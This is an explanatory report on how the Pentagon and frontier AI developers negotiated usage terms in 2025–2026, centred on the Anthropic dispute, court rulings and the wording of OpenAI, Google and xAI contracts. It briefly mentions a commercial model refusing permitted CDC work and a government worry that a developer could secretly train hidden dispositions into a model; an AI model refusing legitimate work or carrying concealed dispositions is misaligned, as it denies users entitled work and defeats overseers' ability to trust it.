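# Negotiating the terms on which governments and militaries use frontier AI, and the precedents those negotiations set

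## What do developers and governments bargain over?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The few companies that train them, known as developers, set terms for their use. The American developers most relevant here are Anthropic (which makes the model Claude), Google, OpenAI and xAI. Governments want these models for office work, and also for analysing intelligence, planning operations and attacking or defending computer networks. The best-documented negotiation over such uses is between these four companies and the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Its talks with Anthropic broke down early in 2026 over two limits that the company would not drop, and the dispute went to court.

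A developer that sells access to a model normally attaches conditions. A military has particular reasons to dislike conditions that the supplier could enforce in the middle of an operation. The value of any condition depends first on whose computer the model runs on.

### How a model reaches a military user

A model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs it. In the simplest arrangement, the developer keeps the file on servers it controls and sells the agency access. Much military use goes through other companies. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ruling of 27 August in Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon, sets out the undisputed facts for Claude. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the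 platforms of Anthropic's partners. Defence contractors also build Claude into products they sell to the government, or use it to make products.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) described similar channels for generative models in general, including data platforms with embedded models, such as the Maven Smart System, and an Army workspace that runs on software from the company Ask Sage. In December 2025 the department added a platform called GenAI.mil. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the platform offers models to the department's three million personnel.

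When a developer supplies a model through intermediaries, its limits on use generally bind the final user only if every contract along the chain repeats them. For Pentagon work, it was the platform partners who agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, which lists the ways a customer promises not to use a model. A prime contractor (the firm that holds the main contract and hires suppliers under it) is in a similar position.

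Cloud delivery keeps the weights in a data centre. Each request travels there over a network, so whoever runs the servers can record the request, block it, install a newer model or cut the customer off. A copy on a device in the field, such as a ship or drone, can work without a connection, which is why it is put there, since an enemy will try to jam the link. The developer then cannot see how the model is used or switch it off. The copy retains whatever training has put into the weights, but not the filters that run on a server, unless someone installs them on the device too.

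Whether cloud delivery leaves the developer in control depends on who runs the cloud. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic at first relied on the idea that the company had backdoor access to Claude after deployment in a national security system. The government later backed away from this, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic has no such access.

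### The four negotiable matters

Most of the public argument concerns **permitted uses**. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was already looser than its commercial one, allowing analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These were Anthropic's red lines, uses that a developer says it will not permit at any price or for any customer. The Pentagon instead wanted an all-lawful-uses clause, which lets the government use a model for any purpose the law permits.

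A usage policy lets the developer decide which uses to prohibit, whereas an all-lawful-uses clause leaves the limits to legislators and courts and, in day-to-day practice, to the government lawyers who interpret the law. According to the court's account, Anthropic objected partly because existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind, and partly because it considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth answered that no vendor should hold a veto over the department. Both positions are coherent, and a better list of prohibited uses would not reconcile them.

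The **safety stack** is the trained behaviour, filters and monitoring that a developer runs with or around a model. In a model refusal, the model declines a request on its own because of its training. In a company refusal, the developer declines to sell, or to sell without a given limit. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, ran into model refusals because it was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. A military buyer has stronger reasons to want fewer refusals. Two documents that the Pentagon released to the news site The Intercept show the department asking OpenAI to minimise refusals. The department and OpenAI replied that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such provision, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon,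 Contracts Reveal*.

**Visibility of use** is what the developer can learn about how the customer uses the model. Anthropic can learn very little about how Claude Gov is used. A monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The US District Court for the Northern District of California therefore described the Pentagon usage policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce. OpenAI may have obtained more visibility. Its amended contract of 27 February 2026 contains a section headed "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received for Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for the documents on their classified deployments, which may contain one.

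Finally, the two sides bargain over **remedies**, or what each may do when the other breaks the terms. A developer might want the right to suspend service, end the agreement or sue. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) targeted suspension, the most immediate of these. It instructs national security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which personnel depend, or prevent its use. It also bars material changes without government approval. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, terminate contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policy, though they may grant waivers of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz, at the Council on Foreign Relations, describe this as a duty to drop AI companies that repeatedly limit government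 use. But the memorandum never mentions usage policies, so to apply it that way an agency would have to argue that a contractual limit amounts to a capability to prevent use.

The four matters interact. A prohibition is less useful to a developer that cannot detect breaches, and detecting them is less useful if the developer can only complain. A refusal trained into the model takes effect without monitoring or a lawsuit, which may be why buyers care so much about the safety stack.

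### The July 2025 awards

On 14 July 2025 the CDAO announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That figure is the most the government may spend on each award and does not show what any company received. The stated purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model uses tools to carry out a series of steps instead of only answering questions.

The Intercept obtained more than 400 heavily redacted pages of contract papers through a freedom of information lawsuit, and they describe something closer to a joint project than a software purchase. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to warfighting, and the Pentagon could give them test data and briefings on missions and threats. The companies would also comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, forecast risks from coming models, and send engineers and policy staff to tabletop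 exercises that simulate real-world scenarios. Later amendments added more deliverables, and OpenAI's also provided for company engineers to work inside military commands.

Prototype work of this kind is commonly done under an "other transaction" agreement, which US law defines mostly by exclusion, as something other than a standard procurement contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement. Most federal purchasing rules therefore do not apply, and the parties can negotiate terms that a standard contract would largely fix in advance, including ownership of data and limits on use. If the prototype succeeds and the original award was competitive, the Pentagon can usually go on to a production agreement without a new competition. Companies with little experience of government sales like the flexibility. But it also meant that Anthropic and the Pentagon had no settled body of clauses to resolve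 the questions that later divided them.

### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

The Pentagon then set out to create a standard clause. On 9 January 2026 it issued three coordinated memoranda, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarises for contractors. In the AI strategy memorandum, the Department of War (2026) declared that it must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Hegseth, who issued it, directed the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to add standard "any lawful use" language within 180 days, by 8 July 2026, to any contract through which the department buys AI services.

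The order is broad because "any contract" includes contractors' products with a model inside as well as direct sales. The Pentagon had already asked Anthropic for the same term in autumn 2025, when the two discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The memorandum turned a position from one negotiation into an instruction for all of them.

The order does not define "lawful" or specify who decides in a disputed case. It also refers to *models* free from usage policy constraints, although a usage policy is part of a contract, not a model. A developer could therefore read the order as covering only contract terms, while an official could read it as also covering trained refusals, particularly as the same paragraph rejects models with ideological "tuning".

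Elsewhere in the memorandum, Hegseth explains the reasoning. He treats military AI as a race and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the degree to which a model does what people intend). He also wants the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for purchases. That demand gives developers some leverage, because a company that cannot access a model after the military deploys it can still decline to supply the next one.

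### What Directive 3000.09 requires

If the law sets the limit, the existing rules on autonomous weapons matter. The main US document is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which dates from November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires that weapons be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. Weapons must pass realistic testing against adversaries who adapt. They must also complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else break it off or request further input from an operator.

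The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The exemptions include operator-supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against incoming attacks by engaging objects, not people. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, are also exempt.

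The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 rewrite that the phrase appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. "Appropriate" has no fixed meaning, and the US told the United Nations in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level of judgment varies with circumstances. In an example from Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one.

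For frontier models, the directive's gaps in coverage probably matter more than its vague wording. The directive excludes autonomous cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system. It may not cover a language model that ranks targets for a human officer or drafts the plan of attack, and according to Just Security, it is unclear where such uses belong. The directive also does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted.

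The directive is also a policy, not a statute, so the Pentagon can rewrite it. The presidential memorandum, dated 5 June in EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), ordered an update within 90 days, or by about 3 September 2026. Just Security still described the revision as pending on 24 July. For now the 2023 text is the one to read, but the deadline has passed and a successor may already be in force. C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that Hegseth has also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. A developer that accepts "any lawful use" because of the directive is relying on a document its customer can change, unless the contract binds the customer to a particular version.

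### Three senses of precedent

People on all sides of these negotiations worry about setting a precedent, and they can mean quite different things by it.

A court ruling can set a precedent by guiding later cases. In August 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism by designating the company a supply chain risk (a finding that excludes a supplier's products on security grounds) and barring it from federal work. The court added that the Pentagon remains free to choose its vendors. A district court's reasoning does not bind other courts, and the dispute did not end with this order. By 1 October, C4ISRNET had reported in a headline that a US appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic.

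A contract template is a precedent in a more practical sense. The "any lawful use" language in the January memorandum is an obvious example. Once a clause is standard, contracting officers insert it by default and the supplier has to argue for removing it, even if no judge has ever ruled on it.

The remaining sense is an expectation about how others will act. Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, he told them that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none had ever raised Anthropic's concerns. The other vendors' conduct placed no legal duty on Anthropic, but Hegseth was using it as the standard for how a supplier ordinarily behaves.

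## How did the talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon break down?

By the time Hegseth made that remark, Anthropic and the Pentagon had been arguing for about five months over limits that the Pentagon was already working under when the dispute began. Most of what outsiders know about the dispute comes from the lawsuits Anthropic filed in two courts in March 2026, which required the government to hand over emails and memoranda and explain itself in sworn declarations. The parties agree on most of the sequence of events but disagree about what Anthropic was asking for and why the Pentagon reacted as it did.

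### The terms before the dispute

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April in the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, Claude Gov came with a usage policy and an addendum specific to government customers. Anthropic had trained the Claude Gov models to handle classified material, which the commercial version may decline to work with. The company says the Pentagon did not object to the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass domestic surveillance, and then embedded Claude in its operations.

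The Pentagon's conduct fits that account. While both bans were in force, its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 Claude received the highest cloud security approvals for unclassified work. The July award followed. In August the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, agreed to make Claude Gov available to all three branches. The US District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that the Pentagon had not seen the restrictions as a sign of a security risk.

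But the lack of objection may only mean that nobody senior had read the terms. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and reviewed the contracts he had inherited. He told Pirate Wires that he found "25 pages of terms and conditions", including a bar on using Claude to plan kinetic strikes (attacks with physical weapons). He blamed the Biden officials who had signed the deals. In podcast remarks reported by SecurityWeek, Michael said he opened negotiations because he needed terms that were "rational relative to our mission set".

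Anthropic calls this an about-face and Michael treats it as an overdue review, and both descriptions fit the events. Michael at first complained about a much longer list of restrictions than the two that later made the news. Anthropic soon agreed to give up most of its restrictions.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

According to Anthropic, talks with the Pentagon about putting Claude on GenAI.mil began in September 2025. The Pentagon told the company to remove every restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

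GenAI.mil was an odd setting for a dispute about weapons. About two months after the platform's December launch, DefenseScoop reported that 1.2 million people had used it, for tasks such as research, spreadsheets and job descriptions. Google's models went live first, and those of xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic were initially expected to follow soon. Neither of Anthropic's two bans was likely to interfere with such tasks, so the argument was more about the terms of the whole relationship, probably including later and more sensitive deployments, than about what GenAI.mil's users wanted to do.

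Anthropic offered to drop all but two of its main restrictions, those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. It objected to lethal autonomous warfare on the grounds that Claude was too unreliable for work in which a mistake could kill American service members or civilians. Better models could in principle remove that objection. The objection to mass surveillance was also partly about reliability, since chief executive Dario Amodei warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But a more capable model would also widen the gap in surveillance law, which only legislators could close. Anthropic also told the California court that giving up the two limits would erode the purpose for which its founders created it, which suggests that it did not see either limit as temporary.

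The Pentagon's case rests on who is accountable for military decisions. Congress writes the limits, courts enforce them, and voters choose the commander-in-chief. On this view, a company that adds its own limits, however few, is deciding questions that nobody elected it to decide. Hegseth later complained of "unelected tech executives", and Fortune (2026) reported on 27 February that Michael had said an AI company cannot sell to the department and then not "let it do Department of War things".

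### Three months of drafts

Anthropic's leaders met Pentagon officials on 4 December 2025. From that day until 4 March 2026, Amodei and Michael negotiated directly, exchanging emails and draft contract language. The US District Court for the Northern District of California, which had the emails, described the private talks as consistently respectful.

On 15 January Amodei set out his proposed guardrails in detail. He wrote that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing how the Pentagon runs its operations. In one email, Michael mentioned the "threat environment" and asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its principle of all lawful uses. Amodei also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

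Anthropic had offered an orderly exit and the removal of nearly all its restrictions, but it would not give up the two bans. The Pentagon's offers are harder to establish because the court described the exchange of drafts without quoting them. Michael may have proposed wording that partly addressed Anthropic's concerns, but publicly the Pentagon conceded nothing. Hegseth wrote at the end that its position "has never wavered and will never waver".

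Michael also had less room to negotiate after Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January, because the secretary had already decided a term that was still under discussion.

The dispute became public at about the same time. In January Amodei published a long essay that called for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies". News reports used unnamed sources to describe both sides' positions, and quoted Hegseth as refusing to use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". On 12 February Amodei discussed the subject with the *New York Times*. In their emails both men complained about the "noise", and Amodei objected to public statements by senior officials. Meanwhile, Michael was widening the talks. In Defense One's *The Pentagon says it’s getting its AI providers on ‘the same baseline’* (2026), he described active discussions with all four developers about what the Pentagon expected of them.

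### From the ultimatum to the last email

Hegseth was cordial for much of the meeting on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable and said he would love to work with it. He closed by giving Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

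Anthropic calls this pair of threats paradoxical, since one treats the company as a danger and the other treats it as indispensable. They are not quite contradictory, because a military that depends heavily on one supplier has more to fear if that supplier becomes unreliable. But Hegseth said nothing at the meeting about Claude being unsafe or vulnerable to being compromised, which suggests he mainly wanted leverage.

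Amodei answered in public on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions and may choose the contractors that suit it. He said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he repeated that AI can undermine democratic values in a narrow set of cases, and that today's technology cannot do some things safely. He concluded that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

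At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. The Pentagon and similar agencies would have six months to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution" and threatened it with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the phase-out.

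In a post on X a little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and forbade every contractor, supplier and partner of the military to do any business with the company. He also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. He wrote that the company's real aim was to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and he called his decision final. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

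Even so, Amodei and Michael kept exchanging drafts. On 2 March Michael completed a four-page memorandum that described Anthropic as an "unacceptable national security threat", and on 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designation. On the morning of 4 March Michael told Amodei that he had gone over the latest draft with the department's lawyers. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was running out of time. Later that day Anthropic received Hegseth's letter, dated 3 March, which put the designation into effect.

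On the same date, *The Information* published what it said was a memo from Amodei to his staff. In it he called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and said that the administration disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump. Hegseth had already signed the designation, so the article cannot have caused it. The article may well have made it harder to win support for a last-minute compromise inside the Pentagon, though neither side has produced evidence that it did. Anthropic sued five days later.

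### Did Anthropic want a veto?

Hegseth and Michael accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. They conflated the technical ability to stop Claude from working with a contractual right to forbid some uses of it.

The government first argued, in a March filing quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour before or during an operation if it felt that its red lines "are being crossed". That argument lost much of its force once the government stopped claiming that Anthropic could reach a deployed model. There was still a narrower worry that Anthropic could quietly train its own moral judgments into a new model before delivering it.

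This worry is harder to dismiss, because nobody can read a model's dispositions directly from its weights. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operations, and the government concedes that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The worry is also hard to reconcile with the ultimatum, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out. Signing an all-lawful-uses clause would not have removed the danger of secret tampering, because Anthropic could have tampered just as easily after signing.

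The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government when it ruled on 25 September 2026 on a parallel designation that Hegseth had made under a different statute. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned in the court's opinion that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

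The accusation of a contractual veto is more specific. In his memorandum Michael wrote that Anthropic had demanded an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Anthropic denies ever asking for one. When the litigation forced Michael to explain the accusation, he cited the meeting of 4 December in a declaration dated 24 March. He stated that Anthropic's leaders had said officials would have to call the company in real time and ask it to authorise any exception to one of its red lines.

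The California court read this as an offer by Anthropic to allow exceptions, and found no evidence that the company had sought any say in operations beyond the usage policy itself. Both readings could be sincere. A ban with exceptions by consent is less strict than a flat ban, but it requires the developer to make decisions during a crisis, when a flat ban would leave it nothing to decide after signing the contract. Anthropic may have seen the call as flexibility, while a commander could reasonably see it as asking a supplier for permission to fight. If Michael's account of the meeting is accurate, the proposal was poor because it gave the Pentagon a concrete example of what it feared.

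In his remaining charge, Michael wrote that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active military operations, for a purpose the existing contract clearly allowed. In his declaration of 17 March, he traced this to a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. According to press reports, the operation in question was the US raid on Caracas.

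The government has not shown what the executive asked. The executive may have been raising a moral or legal objection, or asking whether Claude was technically able to do the job. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the government's papers that showed which. Michael did not claim that Anthropic tried to stop the use, and the government does not dispute that Amodei told the Pentagon, before the penalties, that Anthropic had no objection to what had been done. Still, a second-hand report that a supplier was asking questions about a live operation would have alarmed most military customers, and Michael could naturally have connected it with the phone call he remembered from December.

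### Why the talks failed

The failure to agree on a contract and the decision to punish Anthropic for it may have had different causes, so any explanation has to cover both.

The California court explained the punishment as a response to publicity. It had good grounds: Michael complained in his memorandum about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and the court found no mention of a supply chain risk in the papers until the dispute had become public. The court also relied on the penalties coming one day after Amodei's statement, which is weaker evidence. Hegseth had announced both the date and the penalties on 24 February, before Amodei published anything about the ultimatum, and what he did on the 27th closely matched what he had threatened. The earlier essay, interview and press reports could still have provoked the threat.

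The D.C. Circuit saw the matter differently. In an April order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), its judges said Anthropic's refusal prompted the designation, and in September the court rejected the company's constitutional claims. Whichever court is right about the penalties, publicity does not explain the lack of a contract very well, because Michael was still revising drafts five days after the posts of 27 February.

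The government attributes the breakdown to distrust. Its lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in complete silence. Little in the private emails supports that explanation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found only one message that touched on trust, the one in which Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon. Michael's best evidence, the telephone proposal, dates from the first day of the exchange, and he kept negotiating for three months after hearing it. The distrust may have been real by March, but it looks more like a result of the breakdown than its cause.

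Anthropic's distrust of the government probably mattered more. Anthropic already thought surveillance law inadequate and would have had to rely on the government's reading of it, so no assurance of legality could have satisfied the company. This distrust is hard to separate from the real disagreement over terms, in which the Pentagon insisted on every lawful use and Anthropic insisted on two exceptions. But that disagreement alone can't explain Michael's email of 4 March. The drafts would show whether he and Amodei had found wording that both could accept or he was exaggerating to get a signature.

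The remaining explanation is **concern about other vendors**. In early March, Fortune (2026) reported, Michael said he wanted every developer on identical terms because he needed "redundancy". He admitted that Anthropic was by then far more entrenched in the department than its competitors, which had been slower to send engineers to work with customers. The department cannot easily replace one model with another at short notice if each comes with its own list of forbidden uses. An exception for Anthropic would also have breached Hegseth's January order and given Google, OpenAI and xAI a reason to ask for their own.

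The last step is an inference, because Michael spoke of redundancy and did not say he feared other suppliers would imitate Anthropic. But it would explain why the Pentagon fought so hard over two limits that, as far as Amodei knew, had never obstructed an operation, which the other explanations leave unclear. It also fits the strange overlap in the first days of March. The California court thought it plausible that the government would have quietly made a deal with Anthropic after punishing it in public. Such a deal would have done little to weaken the Pentagon's position with its other suppliers, who had already seen Anthropic punished for refusing.

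## What do the contracts that were signed permit?

Between February and April 2026, Google, OpenAI and xAI each agreed to supply models for classified work under some version of the all-lawful-uses clause that Anthropic had refused. No complete contract is public. OpenAI has published excerpts, a few phrases of Google's agreement have leaked, and a defence official described xAI's to reporters. An unpublished definition or exception could change what any of these fragments means.

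### The wording in public

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) provides the fullest contract text. The company posted it on 28 February, the day after it reached the deal. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", but the excerpts set limits on autonomous weapons, other high-stakes decisions and the handling of Americans' private information. They also rule out domestic law enforcement, except where the Posse Comitatus Act (which limits the military's role in enforcing civilian law) and other laws permit it.

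The government could read "private information" as excluding data that anyone can buy. After a public backlash, OpenAI announced two more sentences on 2 March. Under the first, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the Pentagon "understands" this limit to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with commercially acquired data. The parties had not yet formally signed the change when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported it.

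OpenAI also announced that Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use its services. It has published no contract wording on this. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the contract contains such a provision, because it would keep the models out of urgent intelligence work on the war with Iran. Carson co-founded a political committee that Anthropic partly funds.

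*The Information* reported Google's terms, relying on one person familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reproduces the leaked phrases. The evidence on xAI is even weaker. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard. A defence official confirmed the deal to Axios, but xAI did not comment.

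| Subject | OpenAI: published text and description | Google: leaked terms, via The Decoder | xAI: described to Axios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | "all lawful purposes" | "any lawful government purpose" | "all lawful use" |
| Surveillance of Americans | "shall not be intentionally used" for it | "not intended for domestic mass surveillance" | Nothing public |
| Autonomous weapons | Will not direct them independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Not intended for them "without appropriate human oversight" | Nothing public |
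| Safety stack | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" (company description only) | Google helps to adjust filters at the government's request | Nothing public |

OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. If the leak is accurate, Google does not have those terms, either because the Pentagon did not offer them or because Google did not want them.

On 1 May the Pentagon widened the group by announcing agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection to deploy their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". SpaceX presumably supplies Grok, the model made by xAI, since Elon Musk runs both companies. The quoted phrase comes from a press release, and the contracts may be worded differently. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), some companies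 were already under contract that day while others were still finalising details. Oracle (2026) described its agreement as "for lawful use", and Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to Google's.

Several of these firms mainly provide chips or cloud servers, but a cloud company can also resell another developer's model. Its contract may then determine which limits on the model apply to the military user.

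### What the released documents add

The Intercept asked only for signed, final contracts and obtained the papers with the help of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The papers reveal less about permitted uses than their number suggests. The latest OpenAI amendment The Intercept describes is dated 27 February, three days before the additional surveillance wording, so it cannot show whether the parties ever signed that wording. OpenAI's spokesperson told The Intercept in September that the signed agreement reflects all the company's red lines.

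All four of the 2025 contracts, including Anthropic's, list "autonomous systems" among the areas in which the developer would refine its models, which complicates the companies' public position on weapons. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that this casts doubt on the limits the companies claim to have set. But the term is weak evidence that they broke a promise, because autonomous systems can include supply trucks and surveillance drones as well as weapons.

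One released document, a version of OpenAI's contract labelled "P00003", includes the request for fewer model refusals, but whether it is the signed version is in dispute. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that it was. Hours later, after the site had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer asked it to disregard that answer. Days afterwards the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and promised the correct one, without giving a date. The government had not produced it when the article appeared on 8 September.

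OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the language and removed it when the company objected. This could well be true, but a separate document that both sides signed on 6 February records OpenAI's agreement to an expanded P00003, and none of the released documents is marked as a draft. The Pentagon's denial is also narrower than OpenAI's, since it covers only "active" contracts. The amendment of 27 February has a section under the same heading as the disputed passage, but the government blacked out all of that section's text.

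### What makes a limit binding

Google's leaked agreement reportedly lists domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight" as uses that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for". Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, interprets this wording as not legally binding, so the Pentagon would not breach the contract by using the system in these ways, even if such use would be unwelcome. OpenAI's additions instead use "shall not", which creates an obligation that a party can breach. Google's agreement also denies the company any "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", which supports Bullock's interpretation.

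Google has not publicly answered the legal point. According to The Decoder, a spokesperson called the contract an extension of one from November and said Google remains committed to the consensus against those two uses. In a statement to the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026), the company said it was proud to support national security alongside other leading AI labs. Both statements are consistent with Bullock's view that the clause records a shared intention.

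It is also unclear whether "without appropriate human oversight" applies only to the weapons or to the surveillance as well. If it applies to both, the wording would not even discourage mass surveillance with an analyst in charge. For weapons, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, points out that appropriate oversight does not necessarily require a person to intervene between the identification of a target and the order to fire.

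OpenAI's additions use a stronger verb, but they forbid only surveillance that is *intentional* or *deliberate*, so the ban depends on intent. When American agencies collect Americans' data along with data on foreigners, they call the American part incidental, even if they knew beforehand that it would be large. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of them were Americans, the military acquired sensitive data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without "intentionally" tracking any of them. The digital rights group EFF also singles out "deliberate" as the red flag in the second sentence.

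The procurement lawyer Tillipman (2026) adds in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the contract could fix this by defining domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results, or by requiring special handling whenever such results appear. The excerpts OpenAI has published contain neither provision.

Even a firmly worded promise can add nothing if it is only a promise to obey the law. The clause of 28 February lists the Fourth Amendment and several surveillance authorities, then forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", so it seems to allow whatever those authorities allow. The first sentence of the 2 March text begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", and the effect of that phrase is less certain. Tillipman notes that it could either limit the ban to unlawful surveillance or reinforce the ban. She thinks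 the rest of the published text supports a reading that lets the Pentagon judge what the ban covers. OpenAI can reasonably reply that courts usually prefer a reading that gives a clause some effect, and that a ban on what is already illegal would have very little.

The weapons clause has the same weakness. OpenAI's ban on letting its system independently direct autonomous weapons applies only where the law or Pentagon rules already require human control. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate" human judgment, so the ban may apply to few cases. OpenAI's better argument is that it deploys its models only in the cloud, and it expects a fully autonomous weapon to need a model on board. Cloud-only deployment would prevent its models from controlling a drone that has lost its radio link. But a model in a data centre could perhaps still choose targets and send them to connected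 weapons.

The parties may not agree on what they signed. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, told The Intercept that OpenAI either knows its red lines are "fake" or reads the contract differently from the Pentagon. Either possibility would help explain why the Pentagon accepted limits that sound like those it had just rejected. Tillipman's explanation, which assumes less bad faith, is that OpenAI's contract left interpretation to the government, while Anthropic wanted standalone prohibitions.

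If a limit refers to the law, its force also depends on which version of the law applies. OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so a later change to those rules cannot loosen the contract's limits. The excerpts clearly support this only for Directive 3000.09, which they cite by its date, 25 January 2023. They cite the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) by its year, 1978, but that can hardly mean the original text, which Congress has amended many times. The reference to "applicable DoD directives" has no date. An unpublished clause may settle which versions apply.

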